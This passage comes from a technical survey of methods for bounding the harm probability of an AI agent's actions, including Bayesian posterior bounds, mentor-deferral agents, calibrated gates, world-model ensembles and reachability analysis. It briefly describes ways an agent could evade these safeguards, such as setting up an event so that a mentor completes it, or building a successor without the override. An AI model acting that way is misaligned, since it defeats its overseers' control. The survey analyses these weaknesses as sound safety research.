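Bengio and colleagues first consider observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If the true theory has a positive prior probability and no two theories describe the same distribution, the true theory's posterior probability tends to 1, so from some number N of observations onward it has the highest posterior.

Their Proposition 3.3 uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. After N observations, that theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true theory's, because its product is at least as large and its posterior is no larger. In the table, this theory is C, and the bound is 0.30.

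Nobody knows N. If D is true and the data have so far been misleading, 0.30 is too low, and the program cannot detect this. N can also be large. If an event has a true probability of 1% and a rival theory puts it at 2%, it takes about 1,500 observations on average for the odds of the true theory against its rival to grow by a factor of 100. An agent's data are also rarely independent, since its actions depend on earlier results.

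### Dependent data

If the observations aren't independent, the true theory may never become the most probable one, for example because another theory might always make the same predictions. But the true theory's posterior probability is unlikely to fall very far, which is enough to bound the expected harm.

Let W be 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. Each observation multiplies W by the observation's average probability under the theories, weighted by their posteriors, divided by its probability under the true theory. The expected value of this ratio is its sum over all possible observations, with each term weighted by the observation's true probability. The true probabilities cancel, leaving the average probabilities, which sum to at most 1. W therefore never increases in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale.

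Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, limits the chance that such a quantity ever reaches k times its starting value to at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. If the price had more than a 1 in 20 chance of rising twentyfold, an investor could expect to profit by buying now and selling at that point, which is impossible if the price never rises in expectation.

If four theories start out equally probable, W starts at 4. The chance that W ever reaches 80, which corresponds to a posterior probability of 0.0125 for the true theory, is at most 5%. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior.

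Proposition 4.3 therefore gives a weak bound: the true harm probability is at most the largest product in the table divided by (δ times the true theory's prior). Here the bound is 0.024/0.0125 = 1.92, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1.

Proposition 4.5 gives a stronger bound by first discarding implausible theories, using a rule from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The program ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the program never discards the true theory, because its posterior stays above α and the combined posterior can't exceed 1.

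With α at 0.05, the program keeps C, since 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98, and discards D, since 0.02 is less than 0.05. The bound is 0.30. But with a uniform prior, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.0125. The program then keeps D too, and the bound rises to 0.90. Leaving α at 0.05 to hold the bound at 0.30 reduces the guarantee to at most 80%.

A single δ covers every step and every proposed action, however the agent chooses them. The Bayesian bound therefore doesn't need the fixed sample sizes that Baheri and Wei used.

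The bound's weakness is that it depends on the prior probability of the true theory, which the designer can't look up without knowing which theory is true. With a million equally probable theories, 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00000005. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below this prior, and concede that the designer has to estimate it.

A tiny α is practical when the data quickly separate the theories. Cohen and colleagues show this with a program that imitates a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The program considers about half a million models of the travel agent and uses an α of 10⁻¹⁴. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any retained model assigns to it, and asks the travel agent with the remaining probability. Over 20 runs, it asked an average of 487 times in roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client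 ever left. Every answer was direct evidence about what the program had to learn, and most agents don't get evidence that direct.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Each of the ten arms is described by ten known bits, and the problem also has a hidden string of ten bits. An arm's mean reward is the number of positions in which both its own bit and the hidden bit are 1. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, but it ends early if a reward exceeds a certain limit, which makes the bandit explode. The limit is roughly the mean reward of a typical episode's best arm, so an agent seeking high rewards favors the arms most likely to cause an explosion.

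Each of the 1,024 possible hidden strings gives one theory, and all are equally probable at the start. The experiment compared four gates over 10,000 episodes at several thresholds. The first used the cautious theory of Proposition 3.3, the second used the α rule of Proposition 4.5, the third used the posterior average, and the fourth, a "cheating" gate, used the true harm probability.

The gate blocked almost every action when α was small, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The gate based on Proposition 3.3 was about as cautious as the α rule with a small α, although the proposition's assumptions don't hold here. Even with the cheating gate, the agent died in many episodes at a threshold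 of 0.1, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

A 95% guarantee in this experiment would need an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Above roughly 0.001, the proposition guarantees nothing. It is therefore useful only for very cautious values of α, where the agent can do little under the gate.

In a separate test, the agent picked arms at random with no gate, and Bengio and colleagues compared the α bound with the true harm probability. For large α, the bound was high enough much more often than the theory promises. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the bound was usually too low. It did well overall because of the less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less. Anyone who validates a harm bound should check the dangerous actions separately.

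The posterior average performed well in an experiment that drew the hidden string from the same uniform distribution the agent used as its prior, so the agent's probabilities were correct on average by construction. A designer can't arrange this in the real world, where a wrong prior could make the average far too low.

With 1,024 theories, a computer can go through them all. For realistic problems, Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the posterior, but they expect finding the α set to be much harder. The network's own errors would also need a margin. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a related guardrail, which withholds a prediction if making it would raise the log-odds of harm too far above what they would be if the predictor abstained.

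### Pessimism and the mentor

A gate that refuses almost everything is more useful if somebody competent can take over when it refuses. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent adds theories to a set, from most to least probable under its posterior, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case reward across that set. In the table above, a β of 0.95 includes theories A, B and C, and a β of 0.99 adds D.

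To decide whether to defer, the agent draws a theory of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and computes how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. The mentor acts if that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero, but they give no rate for either.

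Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event. Consider a doomsday theory that agrees with the truth until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Observations made before E can't change the ratio of this theory's posterior to the truth's. As long as the doomsday theory is among the top theories, any plan that immediately triggers E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds another plan or defers. The probability that the agent is ever the first to trigger E is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior of the doomsday theory. If that prior is one in a million, a 95% guarantee requires a β of at least 0.99999995.

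The designer only needs a limit on how much computation it takes to decide whether E has happened, which ensures that the doomsday theory is on the list. The mentor only has to avoid causing E, and nobody has to define or recognise it. This guarantee is strong given how little it assumes about the danger, but it has two gaps.

The theorem covers actions that trigger E immediately. In the deleted-backup example, the agent could delete the backup, call the mentor once the data loss was unavoidable, and still satisfy the theorem. To prevent this, E has to be defined as either the deletion itself or "an action that will probably lead to the loss". The second definition is much harder to compute and may therefore fall outside the theorem.

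The other gap concerns what the mentor does in situations the agent has created. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward. Whatever the value of β, the agent chooses heads noticeably more than half the time. An observer will then become 99% certain that the coin is biased, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice. The theorem still holds if β is high enough, so the flip that brings the observer to 99% certainty must usually be the mentor's. An agent can thus set up an event step by step and leave the mentor to complete it with an innocent action.

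In an AI Alignment Forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) says the agent is "definitely not tractable" and that approximations might lose the safety results. He doesn't know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to trust, and says it might never become much better than the mentor.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, keep the mentor but drop the list of theories. They assume instead that an action the mentor would take in a similar situation is almost as safe in the present one, and that the loss of safety is proportional to the distance between the two situations. With this assumption alone, an algorithm that asks for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.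 But if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes, their algorithm asks at a rate that tends to zero, and its total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's or better. The method decides when to ask and does not compute a harm bound for each action, so an operator can't use it to find out how dangerous a proposed action is.

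### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect without taking a worst case over theories. The agent's true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects familiar behaviour to keep earning them. In a novel situation it can't rule out a permanent reward of −L, and it has little to gain from the risk because its rewards are already near the top of the range.

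A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. The value is a discounted average of future rewards, so if the agent assigns probability p to a permanent reward of −L, the value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. If L is 999, a probability of 0.002 is enough to trigger the override, so the rule works like a threshold on the probability of ruin. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

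The regret theorem compares the agent with its best mentor. The number of the first T steps on which the agent falls noticeably short grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), so the fraction of such steps approaches zero. Cohen and Hutter had no such rate. The safety theorem is also stronger than theirs, since it doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event E and C is a fixed constant, the agent's own optimising policy never triggers E before a mentor does. If L is larger still, E has to happen many times before the optimising policy may cause it.

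The regret bound is tighter when L is small, but the other theorem requires a large L. The regret bound contains the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), and the sum of squared shortfalls it limits can never exceed T, so with L at 999 the bound is vacuous for the first 2 × 10²⁰ steps. Even if C is zero, an event that takes a 100-bit program (about a dozen characters) to recognise requires an L of about 10³⁰. The agent may learn much faster than its bound guarantees, but Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments, and the agent as defined is not computable.

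They list other limitations. The override can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so the agent may never achieve anything its mentors couldn't. The mentors have to remain safe in situations the agent has created, which is the difficulty in the coin example. The agent might also build a successor without the override, and the mentor who then takes control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

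### Calibrated worlds instead of a prior

All the Bayesian guarantees depend on the prior probability assigned to the true theory. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) replaces the prior with calibration on past cases. It is for agents that act on stored memories, which may be out of date or planted by an attacker. For example, an agent may be about to delete a folder because a stored memory says it holds temporary files. In one possible world the memory is correct, and in another somebody has since moved shared results into the folder. A gate allows an action only if it is safe in every world that remains plausible.

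Conformal prediction scores each world by how badly it fits the evidence, such as the age and source of the memory and any conflict with current observations, and excludes worlds that score above a cutoff. To set the cutoff, the designer computes the true world's score in past cases where that world is known. With 2,000 cases and a permitted error of 5%, the cutoff is the 1,901st smallest score. If the new case and the past cases are exchangeable, the true world is kept with probability at least 95%, so the chance of an unsafe action is at most 5%.

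If no action is safe in all the remaining worlds, the program looks for a cheap check that would rule out the worlds in the way. For the folder, it might look up the owner or see whether the path is now a link to somewhere else. If no check is worth its cost, the program defers, abstains or calls a human. Akewar and Ranjan tested this in a simulator with three to six worlds per case, averaging over ten runs of 4,000 cases each:

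| Rule | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-fitting world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Check one random world, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Require safety in all plausible worlds, no checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| Require safety in all plausible worlds, targeted checks | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

Targeted checking more than doubled the number of completed tasks with almost no extra risk, and used only 0.55 checks per case. A Bayesian gate could also use targeted checks, since evidence against theory D in the table above would lower the gate's bound from 0.90 to 0.30. However, the simulator's checks were always accurate, and the safety of each action in each world was known exactly.

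The 5% limit applies to all cases, including those in which the gate refuses to act, so it does not guarantee that at most 5% of approved actions are unsafe. Without checks, the program acted in only 47.2% of cases, and unsafe outcomes made up 2.5% of all cases, or 5.3% of the actions it took. The guarantee also covers one decision at a time, whereas the Bayesian δ covers the whole run.

Even with calibration, the true world needs to be on the list. When Akewar and Ranjan left it out in about 10% of cases, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 2.6% to 10.1%. The program never fell back in these tests, because the remaining worlds could all imply the same wrong action.

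## Does the worst prediction in an ensemble of world models bound the harm?

A program can check 1,024 theories one at a time, but it can't list every theory of what a robot's camera will show next. For environments like this, engineers usually train a handful of neural networks as world models and treat them as the plausible theories. A gate can use such an ensemble to score a proposed action:

1. Train N world models, often five, on the same log of past behaviour.
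2. Start each model in the current situation, apply the proposed action, and let the continuation policy choose the later actions.
3. Add up the discounted harm along the predicted path, repeat many times, and average. The result is that model's estimate of H.
4. Combine the N estimates into one number and compare it with the threshold.

Step 3 takes most of the computation. If an action has a 1% chance of causing harm under a model, 100 simulated runs will miss the harm 37% of the time. It takes about 300 harmless runs to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the chance of harm under that model is below 1%. With five models, 300 runs per model and 500 steps per run, one proposal requires 750,000 predicted steps. Designers often simulate fewer steps and use a learned function to estimate the harm after them, which adds its own error.

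Step 4 can also decide the outcome. Suppose the five estimates are 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.060, and the threshold is 0.05:

| Rule | Result | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Second-highest estimate (80% quantile) | 0.006 | allows |
| Mean | 0.015 | allows |
| Mean plus 1 standard deviation | 0.040 | allows |
| Maximum | 0.060 | blocks |
| Mean plus 2 standard deviations | 0.065 | blocks |

The quantile is lower than the mean here because it leaves out the one model that predicts harm. With five models, no estimate can be more than 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, so the mean plus two standard deviations is always at least as high as the maximum.

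### One model per run, or the worst model at every step

The procedure above keeps the same model for a whole simulated run. A more cautious designer can switch at every step to the model that predicts the most harm, which amounts to robust value iteration with the N models as the uncertainty set.

Suppose data are lost only if a copy job fails and a disk wipe then follows. Model A puts the chance of a failed copy at 10% and the chance of a wipe at 1%. Model B reverses these figures. Each model predicts a 0.1% chance of losing the data, so the maximum of their predictions for the whole run is 0.1%. Taking the higher probability at each step instead gives 10% of 10%, or 1%.

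If model A is right about both events, the 1% figure is ten times too high. But if A is right about the copy job and B is right about the wipe, the true risk is 1% and the maximum over whole runs is ten times too low. The second case is realistic because networks tend to make their errors in different places. By the same induction as for robust value iteration, the step-by-step maximum is a valid bound if, in every situation, some model predicts at least as much later harm as the true probabilities imply, even if it is a different model each time. The maximum over whole runs is valid only if a single model's total is at least the true total.

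Taking the worst model's prediction at each step adds more caution as the horizon grows. Suppose each model's prediction of the harm at each step has an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The highest of five such errors is 1.16σ on average, so taking the worst of five models at each of 100 steps adds about 116σ to the predicted total harm. If each model's predictions are summed over the 100 steps first, its errors partly cancel, and the highest of the five totals is about 11.6σ too high on average.

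### The case with a simple guarantee

If the true harm and the N estimates are exchangeable, each of the N + 1 numbers is equally likely to be the largest. The true harm therefore exceeds the largest estimate with probability 1/(N + 1), or less if there are ties. The largest estimate is an upper bound on the harm with 83% confidence for five models, 95% for 19, and 99% for 99.

The same argument applies to quantiles. The true harm exceeds the kth-highest estimate with probability at most k/(N + 1). With 99 models, the fifth-highest estimate is therefore an upper bound with 95% confidence, and one badly trained network cannot determine the bound by itself. With fewer than 19 models, even the highest estimate gives less than 95% confidence.

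To use the mean plus a number of standard deviations as the bound, the designer also has to assume a shape for the distribution. If the five estimates and the truth are independent draws from one normal distribution, 95% confidence requires a bound 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The textbook figure of 1.64 gives only about 90%, because five numbers are too few to estimate the mean and the spread precisely. Estimates of rare harm are seldom close to normally distributed, since most models may predict almost no harm and one may predict a disaster.

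A Bayesian reasoner with a correct prior can satisfy the exchangeability condition. Given the data, the true world is then a random draw from the posterior, so any N worlds the reasoner draws from the posterior are exchangeable with the true world. The prior in the exploding bandit experiment was correct by construction, so the highest harm probability among 19 strings drawn from the posterior would have been a 95% bound.

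Even then, the guarantee holds only for a proposal chosen without looking at the ensemble. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy optimised against a model can exploit the model's blind spots.

### Why trained networks are not such draws

In practice, the members of an ensemble differ for reasons that have little to do with what the designer doesn't know. *Learning to Plan Optimistically* (2020), for example, varies its models' initial weights and shuffles the order of their training data. The resulting networks are exchangeable with one another but not with the true world, which did not come from the same training procedure. Adding members shows more precisely what that procedure tends to produce. If it produces harm estimates around 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the true harm is 0.10, even a thousand networks are very unlikely to include one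 that predicts at least 0.10.

The shared log is the most obvious cause of shared errors. Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to disaster, and the log contains 1,000 examples of the action. There is a 37% chance that the log contains no disaster, in which case all five networks learn from data in which the action is always harmless. If each network had its own log of 1,000 examples, the chance that none of the five logs contained a disaster would be 0.7%.

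Some designers train each member on a different random resample of the log, a technique called bootstrapping. This captures some of the statistical noise, but a resample can't contain an event that the log lacks. *Hallucinated Adversarial Control for Conservative Offline Policy Evaluation* (Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues, 2023) states that the known proof that bootstrapped models give correct confidence intervals covers only finite sets of states and actions, and holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

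Networks that share an architecture can also share errors. If none of them receives the variable that determines the outcome, or if all of them smooth over an abrupt change, such as the edge of a cliff or a disk filling up, they can all make nearly the same wrong prediction. Where data are missing, a neural network extrapolates from the patterns it has learned, whereas Baheri and Wei's method assumes the worst case. Five similar networks often extrapolate in similar ways.

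### LAMBDA and CERL

Two systems from ETH Zurich use the maximum over several world models to train robots under a limit on harm. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first, LAMBDA. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model, which compresses camera images into a short internal description, called a latent state, and predicts how that description changes. To save memory, LAMBDA trains one network instead of several. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to the weights that the network passes through during training and samples several sets of weights from it, five in the paper's illustration. LAMBDA estimates harm and reward with each set and uses the highest harm estimate in place of the true harm. It also uses the highest reward estimate in place of the true reward, which encourages exploration.

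Safety-Gym consists of six simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal, press buttons or push a box without hitting obstacles. The limit was an average total harm of 25 per 1,000-step episode. After one or two million steps of training, LAMBDA was the only method that met the limit in all six tasks, although it never learned to push the box to its goal. It also found safer and more successful policies than a variant that averaged the five models.

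LAMBDA met the limit at the end of training but not throughout. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) presents CERL, a system meant to fix this. CERL evaluates the policy separately in each network of an ensemble and keeps the most pessimistic result. Its optimiser makes smaller updates to the policy as the estimated harm approaches the limit. On three Safety-Gym tasks with extra obstacles, over five runs of five million steps, CERL was the only method that stayed within the limit throughout training. LAMBDA and a standard method without a world model took about 1.5 million steps to come within it.

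These results are weaker evidence than they may seem that the highest estimate bounds the harm. CERL changed not only the uncertainty estimate but also the optimiser, which As and colleagues believe played a crucial role. The learning curves show medians over five runs, so a single run could have exceeded the limit. Both papers assume that the true world is among the plausible models, and neither reports how often the true harm exceeded the highest estimate. A policy can satisfy a limit of 25 even if its estimated harm is too low, as long as the estimate is far enough below the limit. As and colleagues concede that CERL's theoretical assumptions are hard to satisfy in practice, so the evidence for its safety is empirical.

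### HAMBO: an adversary inside error bars

Rothfuss and colleagues obtain a proof by replacing the finite ensemble with a continuous range of possible next states. Their method, HAMBO, computes a lower bound on a fixed policy's reward before deployment. Reversing the signs in the same argument gives an upper bound on harm.

The world model supplies a best guess μ(s,a) for the next state and an error bar σ(s,a) for each of its coordinates. The model counts as calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every coordinate of the true average next state lies within βσ of the guess, for all states and actions at once. The multiplier β depends on δ. An imagined adversary then chooses a number η between −1 and 1 for each coordinate in each situation, and the simulation moves to

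next state = μ(s,a) + β · η(s,a) · σ(s,a) + noise

The harm bound is the highest expected harm that any adversary can cause. If the model is calibrated, one choice of η reproduces the true world exactly, so the worst adversary causes at least as much harm as the true world does. The chance that the bound fails is δ for the whole future, however many steps it has, because calibration holds for all situations at once. The argument also needs a known harm signal and known random noise that is added to the next state.

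An example shows what the adversary adds. A point has to travel from (−2, 0) to (2, 0) around a dangerous disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The policy being evaluated goes in straight lines via (0, 1.1), passing 0.96 from the centre, just inside the disc. The training data come from a safer policy that passes through (0, 1.6). A model trained on these data predicts that the new route misses the disc, but when the adversary is added, the predicted path enters the disc and HAMBO correctly rates the evaluated policy as unsafe.

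Whether the bound holds now depends on the calibration of the error bars. For Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives an error bar with every prediction, Rothfuss and colleagues prove calibration if the true dynamics are smooth in a sense that the designer specifies in advance. They also prove that the bound converges to the true value as data accumulate, if the log covers the situations the policy will meet. For finite data, they prove a limit on how loose the bound can be, but this limit contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the factor doubles with each step, it reaches about 10³⁰ after 100 steps. In the experiments, the bounds loosened much more slowly.

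Gaussian processes become impractical with many variables and large logs, so HAMBO also has versions based on several neural networks. The designers hold back some data and multiply the predicted spread by a constant that makes it fit those data as well as possible. This step does not establish calibration in the sense of the proof. There are three versions:

- The adversary moves freely within the networks' error bars.
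- The adversary picks one of the networks at every step.
- The adversary picks one network for the whole run. With more than about 20 networks, Rothfuss and colleagues recommend a quantile instead of the worst one.

Rothfuss and colleagues tested all three versions on a pendulum, a hopping robot and a running robot. The logs held 10,000 to four million steps from mediocre policies, and the policy being evaluated was one of the best. Every version gave a valid bound in all five runs of each setting, while methods without an adversary often overestimated the reward, especially for the hopping robot. Picking a network at every step always gave a looser bound than keeping one network per run. They prefer keeping one network per run because it was cautious enough in their tests. On the pendulum over 400 steps, both versions that pick among networks gave bounds so pessimistic that they fell outside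 the plotted range.

Five valid runs in one setting are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. The results across many settings are more reassuring, but they involve ordinary policies on familiar machines, and nobody searched for a policy that would defeat the bound. The proof also assumes the worst adversary, whereas the program has to find one by reinforcement learning and may miss the worst case. If the search stops short, the harm estimate is too low, as it is when robust value iteration starts from zero and stops early.

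### A pessimistic estimate without a world model

The conservative safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues is a network that estimates the probability of failure directly from a state and an action, without simulation. They train it to agree with the recursion for H on logged steps. They also add a second term to the training objective, which pushes estimates up for actions that the current policy would choose and down for actions in the log.

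The effect is easiest to see if the critic is a plain table with one entry for each state and action. Let π(a) be the probability that the policy takes action a in a given state, b(a) the share of a among the logged actions there, and c the weight of the second term. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

estimate = recursion value + c · (π(a)/b(a) − 1)

If the policy takes an action 80% of the time and the log contains it 20% of the time, the second term adds 3c. An action that is very rare in the log gets a very large increase. This term is never negative when averaged over the policy's choices, so the critic overestimates the policy's overall failure probability, apart from sampling errors.

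The training lowers the harm estimates for some actions. If the policy takes the other action 20% of the time and the log contains it 80% of the time, the correction for that action is −0.75c. This matters for a gate that redraws rejected actions until one passes, as theirs does, because actions with lowered estimates are more likely to pass. A neural network shares its weights among all states and actions, so it follows the formula only roughly.

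A critic needs one evaluation per proposal instead of thousands of simulated steps, but its estimates assume the policy it was trained with. A world model can evaluate a new continuation policy, or a new definition of harm, without further training.

### Does disagreement track error?

Many systems use the ensemble's disagreement as a warning sign. A common measure is the average squared distance between the members' predicted next states and their mean. High disagreement shows that at least some members are wrong, but low disagreement is reassuring only if members that agree are usually right.

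*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) relies on this assumption to improve training. It discards an imagined run if disagreement is unusually high at too many steps, and rewards the agent for exploring where disagreement is high. In a driving simulator, the agent earned a reward of 476, against 375 for the system it builds on. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 against 2,449, although it drove 28% further. The disagreement signal helped learning, but the experiment did not test whether low disagreement means low harm.

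Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested the assumption directly for recurrent state-space models, the type that LAMBDA and CERL use. They trained a model five times on each of four simulated control tasks and added an ensemble of five networks that predict the next latent state. They used the model to predict 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar starting states, then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the simulator's.

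The position error grew over the imagined run, but the disagreement did not. Disagreement stayed low throughout when the run started from a familiar state. It began high when the starting state was unfamiliar, but soon fell to the same low level while the predictions stayed wrong. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which imagined runs drift back towards situations that were common in training. The networks make similar predictions for those situations, but the real system is in a different state. In the researchers' comparison, a model that worked on body positions instead of images made unstable predictions, and its disagreement rose.

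The imagined runs also systematically overestimated rewards. Berger and colleagues did not measure harm, but the same drift would be dangerous for a gate. If the log comes from a competent agent, the common situations are mostly harmless, and an imagined run that starts with a dangerous action may drift back to them. This finding may not fully apply to LAMBDA and CERL, because the ensemble here evaluated runs generated by a single model. LAMBDA and CERL generate whole runs with several models, and those runs could spread out more. But if the models share an attractor, their runs would all return to the same harmless situations.

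Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, reached a more favourable result using a single model instead of an ensemble. They trained a video world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks, then used three signals from the model itself, including how much its predictions vary when it generates the same next frame from different random noise. On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the error, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

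The signals also separated tasks where the model failed from tasks where it didn't. When failure meant ending up with worse predictions than repeating the last frame would give, the signals ranked a failing task above a sound one 92% to 94% of the time. The amount of movement in the scene, a much cruder measure, did so 93% of the time. The signals were better than movement at finding tasks where the model ignored the agent's actions, with 87% to 89% against 80%. On ten tasks absent from training, one signal averaged about three times its value on ten familiar tasks, and the model's predictions were far worse.

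The two findings are compatible, because a signal can pick out the sequences and tasks that a model predicts badly, which Hansen and Wang tested, without growing with the error along longer runs, which Berger and colleagues tested. The studies also used different models and measured error differently, as differences between images in one case and between body positions in the other. Variation across random noise has a further weakness, since even a perfect model of a fair coin would give varying answers. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which uses ensemble disagreement to keep robots out of unfamiliar states, warns that plain variance between ensemble predictions likewise mixes aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty.

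Uncertainty estimates that rank errors correctly are enough to decide which proposals a human should look at first, but a harm bound also needs them to have the right scale. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that the uncertainty in a world model for robots orders the errors correctly but misstates their size. With only four independent test runs, even the one-step ranking looked no better than chance, with a positive correlation in 23 of 45 dimensions, which the paper attributes to the small number of runs.

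Rescaling on held-out data, as in HAMBO, can correct error bars that are too narrow by the same factor everywhere, but not ones that shrink while the error grows. Fresh observations help more. When Berger and colleagues let the model update its latent state with a real image at every step, even the errors from unfamiliar starting states declined. A gate gets such an update each time it checks a new action, but to evaluate the deletion of a backup whose loss matters 500 steps later, it still has to predict those 500 steps without new observations.

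## How does reachability analysis bound harm in continuous systems?

Reachability analysis computes which states a system can get into, or be forced into, within a given time. It searches directly for the worst sequence of events, whereas simulated runs can miss a rare sequence that leads to failure. Engineers use it for robots and vehicles, whose states can't all be listed because position and speed vary continuously. The designer specifies a set of possible disturbances, such as all gusts of wind up to a certain speed, and computes the states from which a controller can avoid failure whatever disturbances from that set occur. This shows only whether failure is avoidable from each state, so a further step is needed to turn the result into a bound on harm.

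### A game against the disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which takes its name from the equation it solves in continuous time, treats the problem as a game. A controller picks actions to avoid failure, and an imagined opponent picks disturbances to cause it. Let ℓ(s) be the safety margin of state s, which is negative if s is a failure and positive otherwise. The distance to the nearest obstacle is a typical choice. Let f(s,a,d) be the next state after action a and disturbance d. In discrete time, the safety value is

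V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of min over d of V(f(s,a,d)) }

V(s) is the smallest margin over the whole run if both sides play perfectly. Because of the outer minimum, a single moment of failure makes V negative, even if the system returns to a safe state one step later.

If V(s) is negative, the opponent can force a failure from s whatever the controller does. The states where V is negative form the backward reachable tube. It contains all the failure states and also states where nothing has gone wrong yet, such as one where a car is still some way from a wall but moving too fast to stop in time.

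In the formula, the opponent sees each action before choosing the disturbance. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) gives the opponent the same advantage in continuous time. The opponent may react to the controller's actions so far but cannot anticipate later ones. This assumption is cautious because real wind does not respond to steering.

A program computes V by starting with V = ℓ and applying the equation repeatedly. After k rounds, V shows only whether the opponent can force a failure within k steps, so stopping early understates the danger, as it does when robust value iteration starts from zero.

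A gate allows an action if V is not negative after the worst disturbance, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest worst-case V. The guarantee therefore holds for any agent, as it does with Baheri and Wei's shield, as long as the gate checks every step. Unlike robust value iteration, the calculation contains no probabilities, so it treats a disturbance that occurs once in a million years the same as one that occurs every day.

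### Braking in front of a wall

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². The disturbance, perhaps a wet road, takes away up to d of that braking. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the remaining braking:

| Braking lost (m/s²) | Braking left (m/s²) | Stopping distance | Margin if the wall is 20 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 m | 10 m |
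| 1 | 4 | 12.5 m | 7.5 m |
| 4 | 1 | 50 m | −30 m |

The last column gives V when the margin ℓ is the distance to the wall, which is negative beyond it. With the wall 20 m away, the car is safe if the disturbance can remove at most 2.5 m/s² of braking. If it could remove all 5, the car might never stop. A disturbance set that large would make the analysis as useless as a vacuous bound, because the tube would contain every state in which the car is moving towards the wall.

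Suppose the designer allows for a loss of up to 1 m/s² and the gate checks every 0.1 seconds. At 13 m from the wall, the car can still stop with half a metre to spare. But if the driver holds the speed for another 0.1 seconds, the car will be 12 m away and might not stop in time. The gate therefore brakes at 13 m.

### From a safe set to a probability of harm

Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened before, the disturbance leaves its assumed set with probability at most α. If the system starts outside the tube and the gate checks every step, harm can occur only after the disturbance has left the set at least once. The probability of that within T steps is at most the sum of the probabilities for the single steps, so for a one-off harm

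probability of harm within T steps ≤ T · α

With α at 0.001, the bound is 0.1 over 100 steps. If the departures are independent, the exact chance of at least one is 9.5%, so assuming independence barely tightens the bound. The same argument bounds expected discounted harm by α/(1 − γ), with no fixed horizon. This bound is also 0.1 when γ is 0.99.

In the deleted backup example, with 500 steps and a threshold of 0.01, α can be at most 0.00002, which is also the limit on each one-step prediction's error.

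The bound is usually loose because it counts every departure of the disturbance from its set as harm, and most departures do no damage. For example, if the road briefly reduces braking by 1.2 m/s² while the wall is 100 m away, no harm results. The bound still counts this case because the analysis does not cover what the system does after the disturbance leaves its set.

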